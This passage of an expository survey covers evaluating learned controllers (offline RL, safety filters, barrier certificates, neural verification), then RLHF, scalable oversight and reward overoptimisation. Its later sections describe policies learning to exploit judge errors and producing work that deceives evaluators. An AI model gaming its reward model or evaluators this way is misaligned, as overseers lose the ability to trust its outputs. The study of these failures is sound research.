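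The opposite mistake occurred on Breakout, where IBES tended to pick candidates from early in training. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the small values of those functions, which produce small errors. An extreme case is a function that returns 0 everywhere. If all the reward for braking came at the end of an approach, it would be perfectly consistent at 19 of the 20 decisions but contain no information about when to brake.

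On the small control problems, IBES often did better than fitted Q evaluation when there was little recorded data. The most reliable method there used fitted Q evaluation to pick ten candidates and IBES to choose one of them. Fitted Q evaluation sometimes greatly overestimated the value of a single poor candidate, which matters less when picking ten candidates than when choosing one. On Atari, even this combination did not consistently beat chance.

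### Learning with pessimism

All of these methods need records that cover every candidate policy, and so does a learning algorithm that returns the policy with the highest estimate. Sometimes no behaviour policy can provide such records. For example, if each sequence of 20 two-way decisions leads to a different state, there are 1,048,576 possible sequences, and under any behaviour policy at least one of them has a concentrability coefficient of 1,048,576 or more.

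Pessimistic learning needs much less. It ranks policies by a lower confidence bound on their value instead of the estimate. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, explain the idea for problems with a single decision. Suppose an engineer has records of three braking styles and uses Hoeffding's inequality to compute intervals for their values that all hold at once with 95 per cent confidence.

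| Braking style | Records | Average return | Interval for the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10,000 | 0.85 | 0.835 to 0.865 |
| Late | 1,000 | 0.88 | 0.831 to 0.929 |
| Very late | 5 | 0.97 | 0.278 to 1 |

Very late braking has the highest average, but only because five approaches happened to go well. A pessimistic learner picks early braking, which has the highest lower bound.

The guarantee follows in one line. Write R(a) for the true value of style a, L(a) for its lower bound and â for the learner's choice. If the intervals hold, R(â) ≥ L(â) ≥ L(a) for every style a, and therefore

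R(a) − R(â) ≤ R(a) − L(a).

The learner's policy is worse than any style a by at most the amount by which the learner underestimates a. For late braking, that amount is at most 0.098. The learner has only five records of very late braking, so the true value of that style could be anywhere between 0.278 and 1, but this does not weaken the guarantee for late braking. The learner has found a good policy even though it cannot evaluate very late braking accurately.

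Computing a lower bound takes more work when there are many decisions. For each policy, *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) keeps every plausible value function, meaning every one with a small enough Bellman error on the records. The policy's lower bound is the lowest value that these functions give it, and the learner returns the policy with the highest lower bound. If the recorded drivers always began to brake at least 30 metres from the obstacle, their records are consistent with a value of 0 for a controller that waits until 20 metres, so the learner rejects it. For a controller that brakes at 35 metres, all the plausible functions give nearly the same value, so its lower bound is close to its true value.

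For any comparison policy π_c among the candidates, Jiang and Xie state that the loss J(π_c) − J(π̂) of the returned policy π̂ is, up to a constant, at most

V/(1 − γ) · √(C ln(|F||Π|/δ)/n).

Here V is the largest possible return, n the number of recorded transitions, |F| the number of value functions and |Π| the number of policies under consideration. The important term is C, the concentrability coefficient of π_c alone. Without pessimism, the bound instead contains the largest coefficient among all the candidates. The value functions must include the true action values of every candidate, but only π_c has to satisfy the stricter condition of Bellman completeness.

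This guarantee suits driving records, which *A Tutorial* (2025) notes are limited to what human drivers did. The learner does nearly as well as the best policy the records cover, so it comes close to the optimum if they cover an optimal policy. When the states can be listed explicitly, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites a result by Rashidinejad and others that on the order of SH²C/ε² samples are enough if the optimal policy has coefficient C. With 500 combinations of speed and distance (S), 20 decisions (H), C = 2 and an error (ε) of 1 on a total reward of up to 20, that is about 400,000 samples, ignoring constants.

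This does not contradict the proof that selection is as hard as evaluation. A reliable selector has to find the best candidate even if the records barely cover it, while a pessimistic learner may miss it. If the binary search used a pessimistic learner as the selector, the learner would take the payoff whenever r exceeded its lower bound on π's value, so the search would converge on that lower bound instead of the true value. For the controller that waits until 20 metres, the search would return 0 even if the controller were excellent.

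Researchers disagree about how much advantage pessimism has over other rules. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) proves that, in problems with a linear structure, a pessimistic algorithm achieves the best possible result up to factors of the number of features and the horizon. But *Online Learning with Off-Policy Feedback* (2022) cites work in which pessimism is only one of many rules that are optimal in the worst case. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (2025) reports that, for problems with a single decision, even an optimistic rule, which picks the highest upper bound, matches pessimism up to logarithmic factors. Pessimism does better under a criterion that accounts for how hard the best policy is to learn from the data. Its advantage therefore depends on having records of good behaviour, and a pessimistic learner will usually miss the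 best braking style if that is the one with five records.

### What the guarantee leaves unknown

The guarantee compares the returned policy with another policy but does not give the returned policy's value. If the best braking in the records still causes too many collisions, a learned controller that does nearly as well may too. The operator usually cannot calculate the guaranteed loss either, because C depends on how often π_c would reach each state, which depends on the environment's unknown behaviour.

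A pessimistic algorithm computes a lower bound on the value of the policy it returns, but the bound is valid only if the value functions are flexible enough to represent the true values. The recorded data alone may not show whether they are. The bound is also on the average return, which barely reflects the collision rate.

Under weaker assumptions about the value functions, records that cover one good policy may not be enough. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Additional Covering Distributions* (2023) gives an example in which the records cover an optimal policy, and the learned policy takes an optimal action in every recorded state yet has a return of 0. A braking controller could fail this way if braking now and braking harder a moment later were equally good. If the records show only drivers who braked at once, a controller that waits has made no mistake so far, but it is now in a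 state missing from the records and may fail to brake there. To know that the learned policy performs well, the engineer would need records of the states that policy visits.

The theory also describes algorithms that engineers cannot easily run with large neural networks. Jiang and Xie explain that searching for the lowest plausible value function is hard to do reliably, and that practical versions replace the search with simpler updates to which the guarantee no longer applies. Another common approach penalises the learned policy for choosing actions that the behaviour policy rarely took. This may keep each action close to the recorded ones, but small differences can still multiply over a long episode, as the weights do in importance sampling.

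### Tuning in the environment

Practical algorithms also have settings for how pessimistic to be. In the Atari test, CQL's penalty strength was 0.5, 4 or 5. If the penalty is too weak, the learner relies on unsupported estimates, and if it is too strong, the learner stays close to the recorded behaviour even where the records show something better. Choosing the strength means choosing among the resulting policies, which brings back the selection problem.

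Many published studies avoided that problem by running the policies. Liu and colleagues observe that most papers on learning from records report results for the best settings, found by checking performance in the environment. CQL's developers, for example, tuned its step size this way and built it on algorithms whose settings other researchers had already tuned through live interaction. Benchmark environments are simulators, so extra runs take few resources and put nobody at risk. On a road, the same procedure would mean testing unproven controllers in traffic.

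*A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol that counts these runs. For each learning algorithm, researchers fix a range of settings in advance, draw settings at random from it, train a policy with each and record its scores over many episodes. They then use these scores to simulate tuning. In each simulation, an upper confidence bound bandit chooses which of eight policies to run, one episode at a time, and tends to pick the one with the highest plausible score. After every episode, the researchers record the true average return of the policy that currently looks best. This produces a curve of performance against the number of test episodes, whereas earlier papers typically reported only performance after unlimited tuning.

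Under the protocol, none of the ten algorithms tested did well on all nine datasets. Outside simulated locomotion, the three that learn a model of the environment never ranked above sixth and did not beat simple imitation of the recorded actions. Their developers had originally tested them only on locomotion tasks.

More testing sometimes made the choice worse at first. On a dataset of a simulated hopping robot, one algorithm produced a group of policies that Jackson and colleagues call distractors. Their average score was lower than that of the best policies, but their maximum was higher. Suppose a good braking controller earns 0.9 on every approach, while a distractor earns 1 on 80 per cent of approaches and collides on the rest. If an engineer tries each once, the distractor looks better 80 per cent of the time. With three such distractors, at least one looks better than the good controller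 99 per cent of the time. Repeated trials eventually correct the mistake, but each trial of a distractor has a 20 per cent chance of a collision.

### Tuning from records alone

*Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents TOReL, a method for choosing settings without any runs in the environment, and compares it with tuning by a bandit. The bandit needed many episodes in the environment to identify good settings reliably. The experiments also included selection by off-policy evaluation, but the evaluators used settings that earlier researchers had tuned through live runs. Such a comparison can make evaluators look more useful than they would be to an operator who has only recorded data.

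The evaluator's settings therefore need a selection method too. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025) proposes both a way to choose among candidate evaluators and an experimental protocol for testing such choices. *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (2026) addresses the same problem.

*From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a study of bus control, uses a simpler rule to rank policies. Its policies decide how long to hold buses at stops to keep the gaps between them even, and they learn from records of buses that nobody held. The researchers trained policies with many settings and ranked them by the average value that each policy's critic, the part of the learner that estimates action values, assigned at the end of training. This requires no separate evaluator, but a setting that makes the critic overestimate values will also raise the policy's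 rank. The researchers then checked how well the rule had worked by running every policy for 100 simulated episodes, which an operator without a simulator could not do.

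## Controllers built to be easier to evaluate

So far, the evaluator has had to take the controller as it is. A designer can instead require that the controller be easy to evaluate, and either train it so that its performance is easy to predict or restrict it so that an engineer can prove some of its properties without running it.

### Training for predictable performance

Deshmukh, Schwarzer and Niekum (2025), in *Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, include the evaluator's error in the training objective. Instead of maximising J(π) alone, they maximise

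J(π) − β · E[(Vπ(s) − V̂(s))²],

where V̂(s) is the evaluator's estimate of the policy's value from starting state s. The coefficient β determines how much return the designer will give up for a more accurate evaluation.

The evaluator works like a driving test. The policy first runs briefly from a few fixed starting states in an assessment environment, which may be a simulator or a simplified version of the real conditions. A neural network then uses those starting states and their returns to predict the return from a new state s. For example, it might use five short test approaches to predict how a braking controller would perform on all approaches.

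If the evaluator stays fixed, raising β can never raise the return. Suppose controller X has a value of 0.90 and a mean squared evaluation error of 0.04, while Y has a value of 0.88 and an error of 0.01. With β = 0.5, X scores 0.88 and Y 0.875, so training favours X. With β = 1, the scores are 0.86 and 0.87, and training favours Y. In general, let π₁ be the best policy for β₁ and π₂ the best for a larger β₂, with values J₁ and J₂ and errors E₁ and E₂. Each policy is the best for its own coefficient, so

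J₁ − β₁E₁ ≥ J₂ − β₁E₂ and J₂ − β₂E₂ ≥ J₁ − β₂E₁.

Adding the two inequalities gives (β₂ − β₁)(E₁ − E₂) ≥ 0, so the error cannot rise. The first inequality then gives J₁ − J₂ ≥ β₁(E₁ − E₂) ≥ 0, so the return cannot rise either. With a very large β, training may produce a useless policy. A controller that never brakes and always collides has a value of exactly 0, which is easy to predict, and it scores higher than X and Y once β exceeds 88.

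The trade-off is milder if the evaluator learns too. After a period of ordinary training, Deshmukh and colleagues alternate between fitting the evaluator to the returns of recent policies and updating the policy. The policy updates use the return of a single run in place of Vπ(s). The squared error then includes the variance of the returns, so the penalty also favours policies whose returns vary little from run to run.

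They tested the method on three simple video games and three simulated robots, with 20 random seeds each. In the games, a fixed evaluator produced the predicted trade-off, while training both together kept returns close to those of ordinary training and the error generally low. The assessment runs added less than 1 per cent to the number of simulated steps. For the robots, they compared the new evaluator with off-policy methods applied to ordinarily trained policies:

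| Mean absolute error of the value estimates | HalfCheetah | Reacher | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted Q evaluation | 29.2 | 62.2 | 46.6 |
| Per-step importance sampling | 5.3 | 37.3 | 28.4 |
| Doubly robust | 7.3 | 35.3 | 15.8 |
| Evaluator trained with the policy | 4.2 | 13.9 | 16.5 |

The robots' returns were between 99.9 and 105.2 per cent of those from ordinary training. Only the result on Reacher is clearly better than every alternative. On HalfCheetah, the lead over per-step importance sampling is little more than one standard error, and on Ant the doubly robust estimator did about as well.

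In a further test, the policy's real task was to steer around obstacles, but the assessment took place in an open field with steps twice as long. The best off-policy method had an error of 2.11 on the ordinary policy and 1.97 on the evaluation-aware one. The jointly trained evaluator had an error of 1.65, so most of the improvement came from the evaluator rather than from the change in the policy.

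Training used runs in the real task throughout, and the evaluator learned from those runs to allow for the obstacles. The method therefore does not help an operator who refuses to run an unproven controller near traffic. An operator who can run one could also use random testing, but the comparison does not include it. The method is designed to predict average returns, which barely reflect how often a controller collides.

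### When safety removes the evidence

A designer can train an evaluator to predict danger instead. Many algorithms for safe reinforcement learning use a feasibility function, which indicates whether a policy will eventually violate a safety constraint from a given state. One version is F(s) = E[γᴺ], where N is the number of steps until the first violation. With γ = 0.97, F is 0.74 if the violation comes after 10 steps, 0.05 if it comes after 100, and 0 if it never comes.

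*Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) extends policy iteration with a function that marks states as safe. Each round raises the return in those states and reduces the danger in the others. The paper proves that, for problems with finitely many states and no randomness, the safe region never shrinks and the policy converges to the best safe one.

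Learning the function from data is harder, because a policy produces fewer violations to learn from as it becomes safer. The estimate of F then gets worse, and training on a bad estimate can make the policy less safe again. *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (Yang, Teh and colleagues, 2026) calls this the safety paradox. Ordinary rewards have the opposite effect, because a better policy collects more of them to learn from.

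Their argument rests on an upper bound for the relative error of F, which grows with the mean and variance of N. In their simplest example, an agent moves one step towards a hazard with probability p and one step away otherwise. If it starts 10 steps from the hazard, it gets there after 12.5 steps on average with p = 0.9 and after 50 with p = 0.6. For an estimate from 100 runs with γ = 0.97, lowering p from 0.9 to 0.6 raises the bound from about 2 per cent to more than 500 per cent. The typical error also rises, but only from about 0.8 to 6 per cent, so the bound greatly exaggerates the effect of lowering p.

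The proof also covers only states from which the policy is certain to violate the constraint eventually, but a good braking controller completes most approaches safely. The earlier formula for rare events leads to the same conclusion for such a controller, because the relative error grows as collisions become rarer.

As a remedy, Yang, Teh and colleagues train a second policy to violate the constraint while staying similar to the main policy. When more than 95 per cent of recent states look safe, the second policy starts collecting half of the data, while the total stays the same. Per-step importance sampling corrects for the difference between the two policies. If the main policy brakes late with probability 0.01 and the second policy with probability 0.5, one late decision multiplies the weight by 0.02, and two multiply it by 0.0004.

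To keep these weights from vanishing, the method limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policies, a measure of how much their action probabilities differ. The limit of 5 is loose because it allows a typical ratio of e⁻⁵, or 0.7 per cent, at every step. This limit worked in the experiments, but the average rate of violations was 20 times as high with a limit of 10.

Yang, Teh and colleagues tested the method on 14 simulated tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a standard benchmark for safe reinforcement learning. On average, it had the fewest violations of the nine algorithms compared, and its return was very close to the highest. In most tasks, adding the second policy made violations about ten times as large a share of the data. When a robot had to reach a goal without entering hazards, the number of violating steps per episode fell from 0.61 to 0.09, while the return fell slightly,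 from 26.5 to 25.8. For a hopping robot with a speed limit, violating steps fell from 2.23 to 0.33 and the return rose. On an object-pushing task, they fell from 0.78 to 0.44, but this drop was smaller than the variation among the five seeds.

These rates are still far too high for the braking controller. Even if every violation lasted for all 20 decisions of an approach, 0.09 violating steps per episode would mean a failure in about 1 approach in 220. Yang, Teh and colleagues point out that the extra violations are harmless only because training takes place in a simulator. The function therefore learns about the dangers in that simulator.

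### Overriding unsafe actions

A safety filter checks each action before the system carries it out, and replaces any action that could make a failure unavoidable. Suppose the braking controller decides every 0.2 seconds, the car is travelling at v metres per second, the obstacle is d metres away, and the brakes can always slow the car by at least 8 m/s². The car then needs at most v²/16 metres to stop. If the controller waits, the car travels another 0.2v metres before the next decision. The filter therefore lets it wait only if

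d ≥ v²/16 + 0.2v,

and otherwise applies the brakes. At 20 metres per second, the filter takes over at 29 metres. A filter designed for brakes that manage only 3 m/s² would take over at 71 metres, which is also safe with the better brakes but prevents the controller from using many good approaches.

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that a perfect filter does not reduce the return that a learner can eventually reach, compared with the best policy that never fails. Engineers have often assumed that filtering reduces performance. A perfect filter allows every action after which the system can still avoid failure for ever, and replaces all others. Any policy that runs through the filter takes only safe actions, so it earns no more than the best safe policy. The filter does not change the best safe policy's actions, so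 that policy still earns its full return. The highest return achievable with the filter therefore equals that of the best safe policy, and an algorithm that converges on ordinary problems will converge to it. The operator must deploy the policy with the same filter, because the policy may never have learned to avoid the actions that the filter replaces.

The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists, that every episode starts in a state from which failure is avoidable, and that the environment does not change. "Avoidable" here means the probability of failure is exactly zero. If the brakes have a one-in-a-billion chance of failing completely whenever the car moves towards an obstacle, moving towards an obstacle is never safe in this sense. The designer has to exclude brake failure from the model before the theorem can apply.

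Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium. In one task, the car had to reach a goal without hitting pillars or walls, and in the other it had to drive fast along a circle inside walls. The first filter used a learned function to judge whether an action was safe. The second simulated the proposed action followed by a learned emergency manoeuvre, and allowed the action only if the car could reach a known safe state, such as a standstill, within a fixed number of steps.

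With the simulating filter, the car had no violations in either task across five seeds, even during training. With the learned filter, it had some, but fewer than with either of two methods without a filter. Final returns with both filters were at least as high as with those methods, and the simulating filter's return was clearly higher on the circle task. The learned function made mistakes because it was an approximation. Calculating it exactly becomes impractical beyond about six continuous state variables, and these tasks have more than 40.

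If a filter works, the learned controller cannot cause a collision, so an engineer only has to check the controller's average return, which takes 738 episodes for a margin of 0.05. The same filter works for later versions of the controller, so retraining no longer requires another 300,000 approaches without a collision. To establish safety, engineers have to evaluate the filter instead, including its measurements of speed and distance, its emergency manoeuvre and its model of the brakes. In a benchmark, the filter can look ahead with the same simulator that determines the outcome, but on a road its model will differ from the real car.

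An imperfect filter also has to be tested together with its controller. Suppose the filter fails in 1 of every 1,000 interventions. If the controller needs an intervention in 1 of every 100 approaches, the car collides once in 100,000 approaches, which just meets the limit. The car would collide ten times as often with a controller that needs an intervention in 1 of every 10 approaches.

### Proving safety over a region

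An engineer can prove that the braking filter works without a single test run. Define

B(d, v) = v²/16 − d,

the stopping distance minus the distance to the obstacle. The car can never collide if B meets three conditions:

- B ≤ 0 in every starting state.
- B > 0 in every collision state.
- If B ≤ 0 at one decision, it stays at or below 0 until the next.

The first and third conditions keep B from rising above 0, and the second means that B would have to rise above 0 for a collision to happen, so no collision can occur. Control engineers call such a function a barrier function, and checking its conditions can replace estimating the collision probability.

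The first condition means that every approach must begin with enough room to stop. The second holds because d is negative in a collision, so B must be positive. For the third, suppose first that the controller waits. B then rises by 0.2v, and the filter allows this only if the result is still at most 0. If the car brakes with deceleration a over x metres instead, v² falls by 2ax and d falls by x, so the new value of B is

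(v² − 2ax)/16 − (d − x) = B + x(1 − a/8).

If a is at least 8, B does not rise. The proof covers every speed and distance, whatever the learned controller chooses, whereas random testing can only put a limit on the collision rate.

A Lyapunov function is a similar certificate for reaching a target. It is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and decreases at every step. If a cruise controller halves its speed error e at each step, e² is a Lyapunov function because it falls to a quarter of its previous value each time.

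Checking these certificates took a few lines, but finding them required some understanding of the system. For more complicated systems, designers train a neural network to serve as the certificate. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) describes how to do this in a loop. A verification program searches for a state that violates the conditions, the designer adds that state to the training data, and the process repeats until the program proves that no such state remains. If the loop never succeeds, the controller may still be safe, because the search may have missed a valid certificate.

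### Verifying neural controllers

Verification is harder when the controller is a neural network and no simple filter limits its actions. The verifier has to bound the network's output over a whole region of states, and rough bounds quickly become too loose to be useful. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic treats the two terms of x − x as unrelated and gives a range of −1 to 1, although the result is always 0. Such errors build up from layer to layer and from one decision to the next.

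Newer methods use linear bounds, which track how quantities depend on each other. If the bounds for a region are too loose to prove the property, the verifier splits the region and tries again on each part, a procedure called branch and bound. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) applies linear bounds to neural barrier functions. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) still calls verification the main challenge in training neural Lyapunov functions, and uses bounds on a network's slope and curvature to rule out regions sooner.

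Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, apply branch and bound to a controller and its surroundings together. Their program, CLIPPER, computes a box that contains every state the system could be in after each step, and checks that the boxes avoid all unsafe states and end up inside the goal. They tested it on 12 problems from a 2025 verification competition. On four of these, the required property does not hold. The other eight show what verifiers can and cannot yet prove:

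| Problem | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA, the best earlier tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 s | 60 s |
| Oscillating cart (TORA 1) | 4 | 20 | 0.7 s | 2 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 s | No proof |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79 s | 13 s |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 865 s | 265 s |
| Navigation 2 | 4 | 30 | 106 s | 7 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | No proof | No proof |
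| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | No proof | No proof |

None of the six tools compared could verify the quadrotor or the docking problem. The docking problem has only four state variables, so the number of variables is not the only obstacle. CLIPPER was slower than CORA on the unicycle and navigation problems, probably because its boxes cannot rotate with the set of possible states and so include states the system can never reach. When a verifier finds no proof, the controller may be safe or unsafe.

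The successful proofs cover a limited number of steps of a simplified system. Akinwande and colleagues replaced the continuous motion in the original problems with discrete steps, and they note that results for one version do not automatically hold for the other. The controllers also take only a few numbers as input, such as position and speed, whereas many learned controllers take camera images with thousands of pixels.

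### Where the difficulty goes

Critics can object that these methods only move the difficulty into the model or the specification. The braking proof shows how this can happen. Its reasoning is correct, but it assumes that the brakes manage 8 m/s². If they manage only 3 m/s², B rises by five eighths of a metre for every metre travelled. A car that starts to brake at 20 metres per second, 50 metres from the obstacle, begins with B at −25 and hits the obstacle at 10 metres per second with B at 6.25.

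The objection is partly right. Suppose the proof depends on three assumptions: that the brakes are strong enough, that the distance measurements are accurate and that the car detects every obstacle. A collision can then happen only if at least one of them fails. To keep the collision rate below 1 in 100,000 approaches, the engineer might allow each assumption to fail in at most 1 in 300,000. Confirming all three by random testing, with 95 per cent confidence overall, takes about 1.2 million failure-free checks of each, four times the 300,000 approaches needed to test the whole controller.

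However, the checks can be much easier to carry out. The car can compare its distance measurements with the rotation of its wheels on every ordinary approach, so a fleet of 1,000 cars that each make 30 approaches a day would complete 1.2 million checks in 40 days. Testing the brakes requires hard stops but no obstacle, so the tests don't wreck cars. The results also remain useful when the designer retrains the controller, if the brakes and sensors stay the same.

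Obstacle detection has no comparable shortcut. If the camera misses an unlit trailer, the filter has no distance to check, and the car may not record that anything was there. To count such misses, the engineer needs another source of information about what was on the road. A proof that covers detection would need a formal description of every image that contains an obstacle, which nobody knows how to write. The engineer still has to rely on testing for detection, and rare failures make that testing difficult.

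## Evaluation by people and by learned models

An engineer can count collisions even without a formal description of obstacles, but many tasks have nothing comparable to count. No simulator or formula can score a summary, a large computer program or a research plan, so either a person or a model trained to predict human judgments has to evaluate it.

The usual way to train such a model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give each answer a score that predicts their choices. RLHF commonly assumes that a person prefers answer a to answer b with probability

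e^R(a) / (e^R(a) + e^R(b)),

so an answer that leads by 1 point wins 73 per cent of comparisons, and one that leads by 2 points wins 88 per cent. A language model then serves as the policy, with the prompt as the state and the answer as the action, and learns to produce answers with high scores. Jan Leike, in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, an essay on OpenAI's plans for safety research, reports that InstructGPT, an early model of this kind, needed about 50,000 human comparisons for about 300,000 training episodes.

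### The case that judging is easier than doing

Much of Leike's optimism rests on the principle that evaluation is easier than generation. He wants AI systems to do alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems act as intended) while people check the results. If checking work is easier than producing it, people with AI assistants can judge systems about as capable as those assistants. People can then use these judgements to train the systems on tasks that people could not do themselves.

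The clearest examples of problems whose solutions are easier to check than to find come from mathematics. Cook (2024) gives the example of factoring the product of two 1,000-digit primes in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*. Finding the primes is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second. Most computer scientists believe that the class NP contains many problems like this. Wei's examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* include sudoku and a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, although anyone can quickly see whether it works.

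Leike finds the same pattern in everyday life. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match that they could not play in. Buyers can compare smartphones without being able to build one. Employers spend far less time assessing an employee's work than the employee spends doing it. If these assessments were useless, firms that skipped them should outcompete firms that did them.

Leike's most interesting example is peer review, because academic research is notoriously hard to judge. He estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Yet separate committees agreed on 77 per cent of decisions to accept or reject, and on 94 per cent when it came to accepting the highest-rated papers. The 77 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter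 of the papers at random would agree 62.5 per cent of the time. Agreement also does not show that a decision is correct, and Leike claims only that reviewers can judge whether a paper belongs at NeurIPS, not whether it advances knowledge.

Models can also help people with evaluation. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike considers a language model that writes a whole code base, with bugs too subtle for a human reader to find reliably. If a second model points to a line and gives an input that makes it fail, the reader only has to check that claim. In an experiment on summaries, critiques written by a model helped people find 50 per cent more flaws than they found without help.

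Leike proposes a randomised trial to measure whether such help works. Someone inserts a subtle flaw into a real answer, and evaluators see either the original or the flawed version, with or without an assistant. Inserting the flaw creates a known right answer for a task that otherwise has none. The results can be misleading if the inserted flaws are easier to find than natural ones, or if the assistant detects the tampering instead of the flaw.

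Leike would then repeat the process, with people using assistants they can check to help them check more capable ones. He regards it as an open problem to know when to trust an assistant on a task that nobody can check directly.

### Hidden flaws and the size of the advantage

Critics accept most of these examples but doubt that they carry over to safety. Spectators and buyers judge ordinary performance, which is also easy to measure by random testing. A reviewer can tell which of two phones is nicer to hold, but not whether one battery in 100,000 will catch fire. Similarly, users can see that a website displays photographs but can't see whether it keeps passwords secret. The examples may also be a biased sample, because people prefer to buy, outsource and hold contests in things whose quality they can see.

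Recognising a subtle flaw can be as hard as avoiding it. An author can stick to methods they understand, but an evaluator has to assess whatever they are given. Cook's example can also be reversed so that evaluation is the harder task. Anyone can produce a number with exactly two prime factors by multiplying two primes, but there is no known quick way to confirm this property from the number alone. Leike gives similar exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than judging whether a scribble is your signature, and if an evaluator may not run a piece of code, rewriting it from scratch may be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it.

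Defenders of the principle reply that the evaluator can demand proof. If the supplier sends the two primes along with the number, checking is easy, and if the supplier doesn't, the evaluator can reject the number. Leike agrees and would discard any work that people cannot rigorously evaluate. People would then lose good work that comes without a checkable explanation. He discusses a system that predicts biological processes well enough to design a drug but cannot explain why the drug works. People would have to run trials, which would miss very slow side effects. He concedes that people with assistants would then be no better at evaluating drugs than the system is at designing them.

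Confirming that no bugs remain is also much harder than confirming a reported bug. Suppose a program has ten subtle bugs, and an assistant has an independent 80 per cent chance of finding each one. The engineer can confirm and repair about eight of them, but the chance that none remains is only 11 per cent. To raise that to 95 per cent, the assistant would need a 99.5 per cent chance of finding each bug. An assistant built from the same model as the author may also miss the same bugs the author did.

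Evaluation may be easier than generation but still too hard. On Leike's figures, reviewing a paper takes about 12 hours, roughly an eightieth of the time needed to write it. If AI systems wrote 1,000 papers a week, reviewing them would still occupy 300 people full time. Twelve hours may also be enough to reject a bad paper but not to establish that a good-looking one is right. Psychologists built on some published findings for years before other researchers failed to reproduce them. How much such mistakes matter depends on how the research is used. A research programme can survive many mistaken papers if later work corrects them, but it cannot survive a mistake in the method that keeps a dangerous system under control.

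Leike also argues that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, human researchers would be in trouble too, since whoever solved alignment could not convince anyone else that they had. Critics worry instead that people too easily accept informal arguments with hidden flaws. The history of cryptography supports this worry, since designers have often trusted ciphers that others later broke.

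Both sides can be right about different kinds of work. Judging work is much easier than producing it when a correct answer comes with a short proof. The advantage is much smaller when a single hidden flaw matters and nobody can say exactly what to look for. Leike agrees that work designed to deceive the evaluator may be much harder to judge. Training can produce such work unintentionally, because it rewards whatever the judge scores highly.

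### What optimisation does to an imperfect judge

Suppose a language model's answers have true qualities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a judge scores all but 1 in 1,000 correctly. Each exception contains a false claim so persuasive that the judge gives the answer the top score of 1, although its true quality is 0. The judge's average error is only 0.001. If the model writes n answers and we keep the one with the highest score, that answer is free of such claims only if all n are, so its expected true quality is 0.999ⁿ · n/(n + 1).

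| Answers to choose from | Average score of the chosen answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.37 |

Selecting the highest-scoring answer improves quality up to about 30 answers. With more answers, the score keeps rising but the true quality falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) calls this overoptimisation and describes it as an extreme form of Goodhart's law, by which a measure loses its value once people optimise for it. Gao and others demonstrated it in 2023 using a fixed reward model in place of human judges, which let them measure the true reward exactly. As training moved the policy away from its starting point, the true reward rose and then fell.

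Fresh test episodes remove selection bias but not this problem, because a policy that has learned to produce answers the judge overrates will keep producing them. The engineer therefore also needs a different judge.

A judge's errors do not always do harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a judge that scores every answer too high by the same amount still ranks them all correctly. Whether errors do harm depends on how they relate to the behaviour that optimisation favours. In one case the paper cites, a changed prompt raised the score for a system's explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the system had only picked up the expected wording and was no more precise at identifying defects.

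*Chasing the Tail* (2025) attributes the harm to errors in judging the highest-scoring answers. In its analysis, training with moderate optimisation is nearly optimal if the judge correctly ranks the top 10 per cent of answers, even if it misgrades all the others. The judge in the table scores 99.9 per cent of answers correctly, but its errors are all at the top.

Engineers can collect new human judgements on the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows overoptimisation, but each round helps less than the one before. Methods that train the policy directly on human comparisons, without a reward model, deteriorate in a similar way.

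### Low average error, worst possible policy

In a summary of their paper *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues (2025) ask when a low average error in the reward model guarantees a good policy. They measure this error on the model's training distribution, as a fraction of the range of true rewards. They divide the policy's regret by the gap between the best and worst policies, so that 0 is optimal and 1 is the worst possible.

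Suppose passengers rate three braking styles, and a reward model learns from the ratings.

| Braking style | Share of the data | True reward | Learned reward | Contribution to the average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 70% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Abrupt | 29.9% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Very late | 0.1% | 0 | 1.1 | 0.0011 |

The learned reward has an average error of about 0.1 per cent. But a policy that maximises the learned reward always brakes very late and therefore has a regret of 1.

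More generally, if some policy has a regret of at least L, and the states and actions it visits make up less than a share ε of the data, then a reward model can have an average error of at most ε and still make that policy look best. This can happen if the model overestimates the reward for those states and actions and is accurate everywhere else. The earlier bounds for approximate evaluators avoided this problem by limiting the error for every action in every state, which is a much stronger requirement than a low average error.

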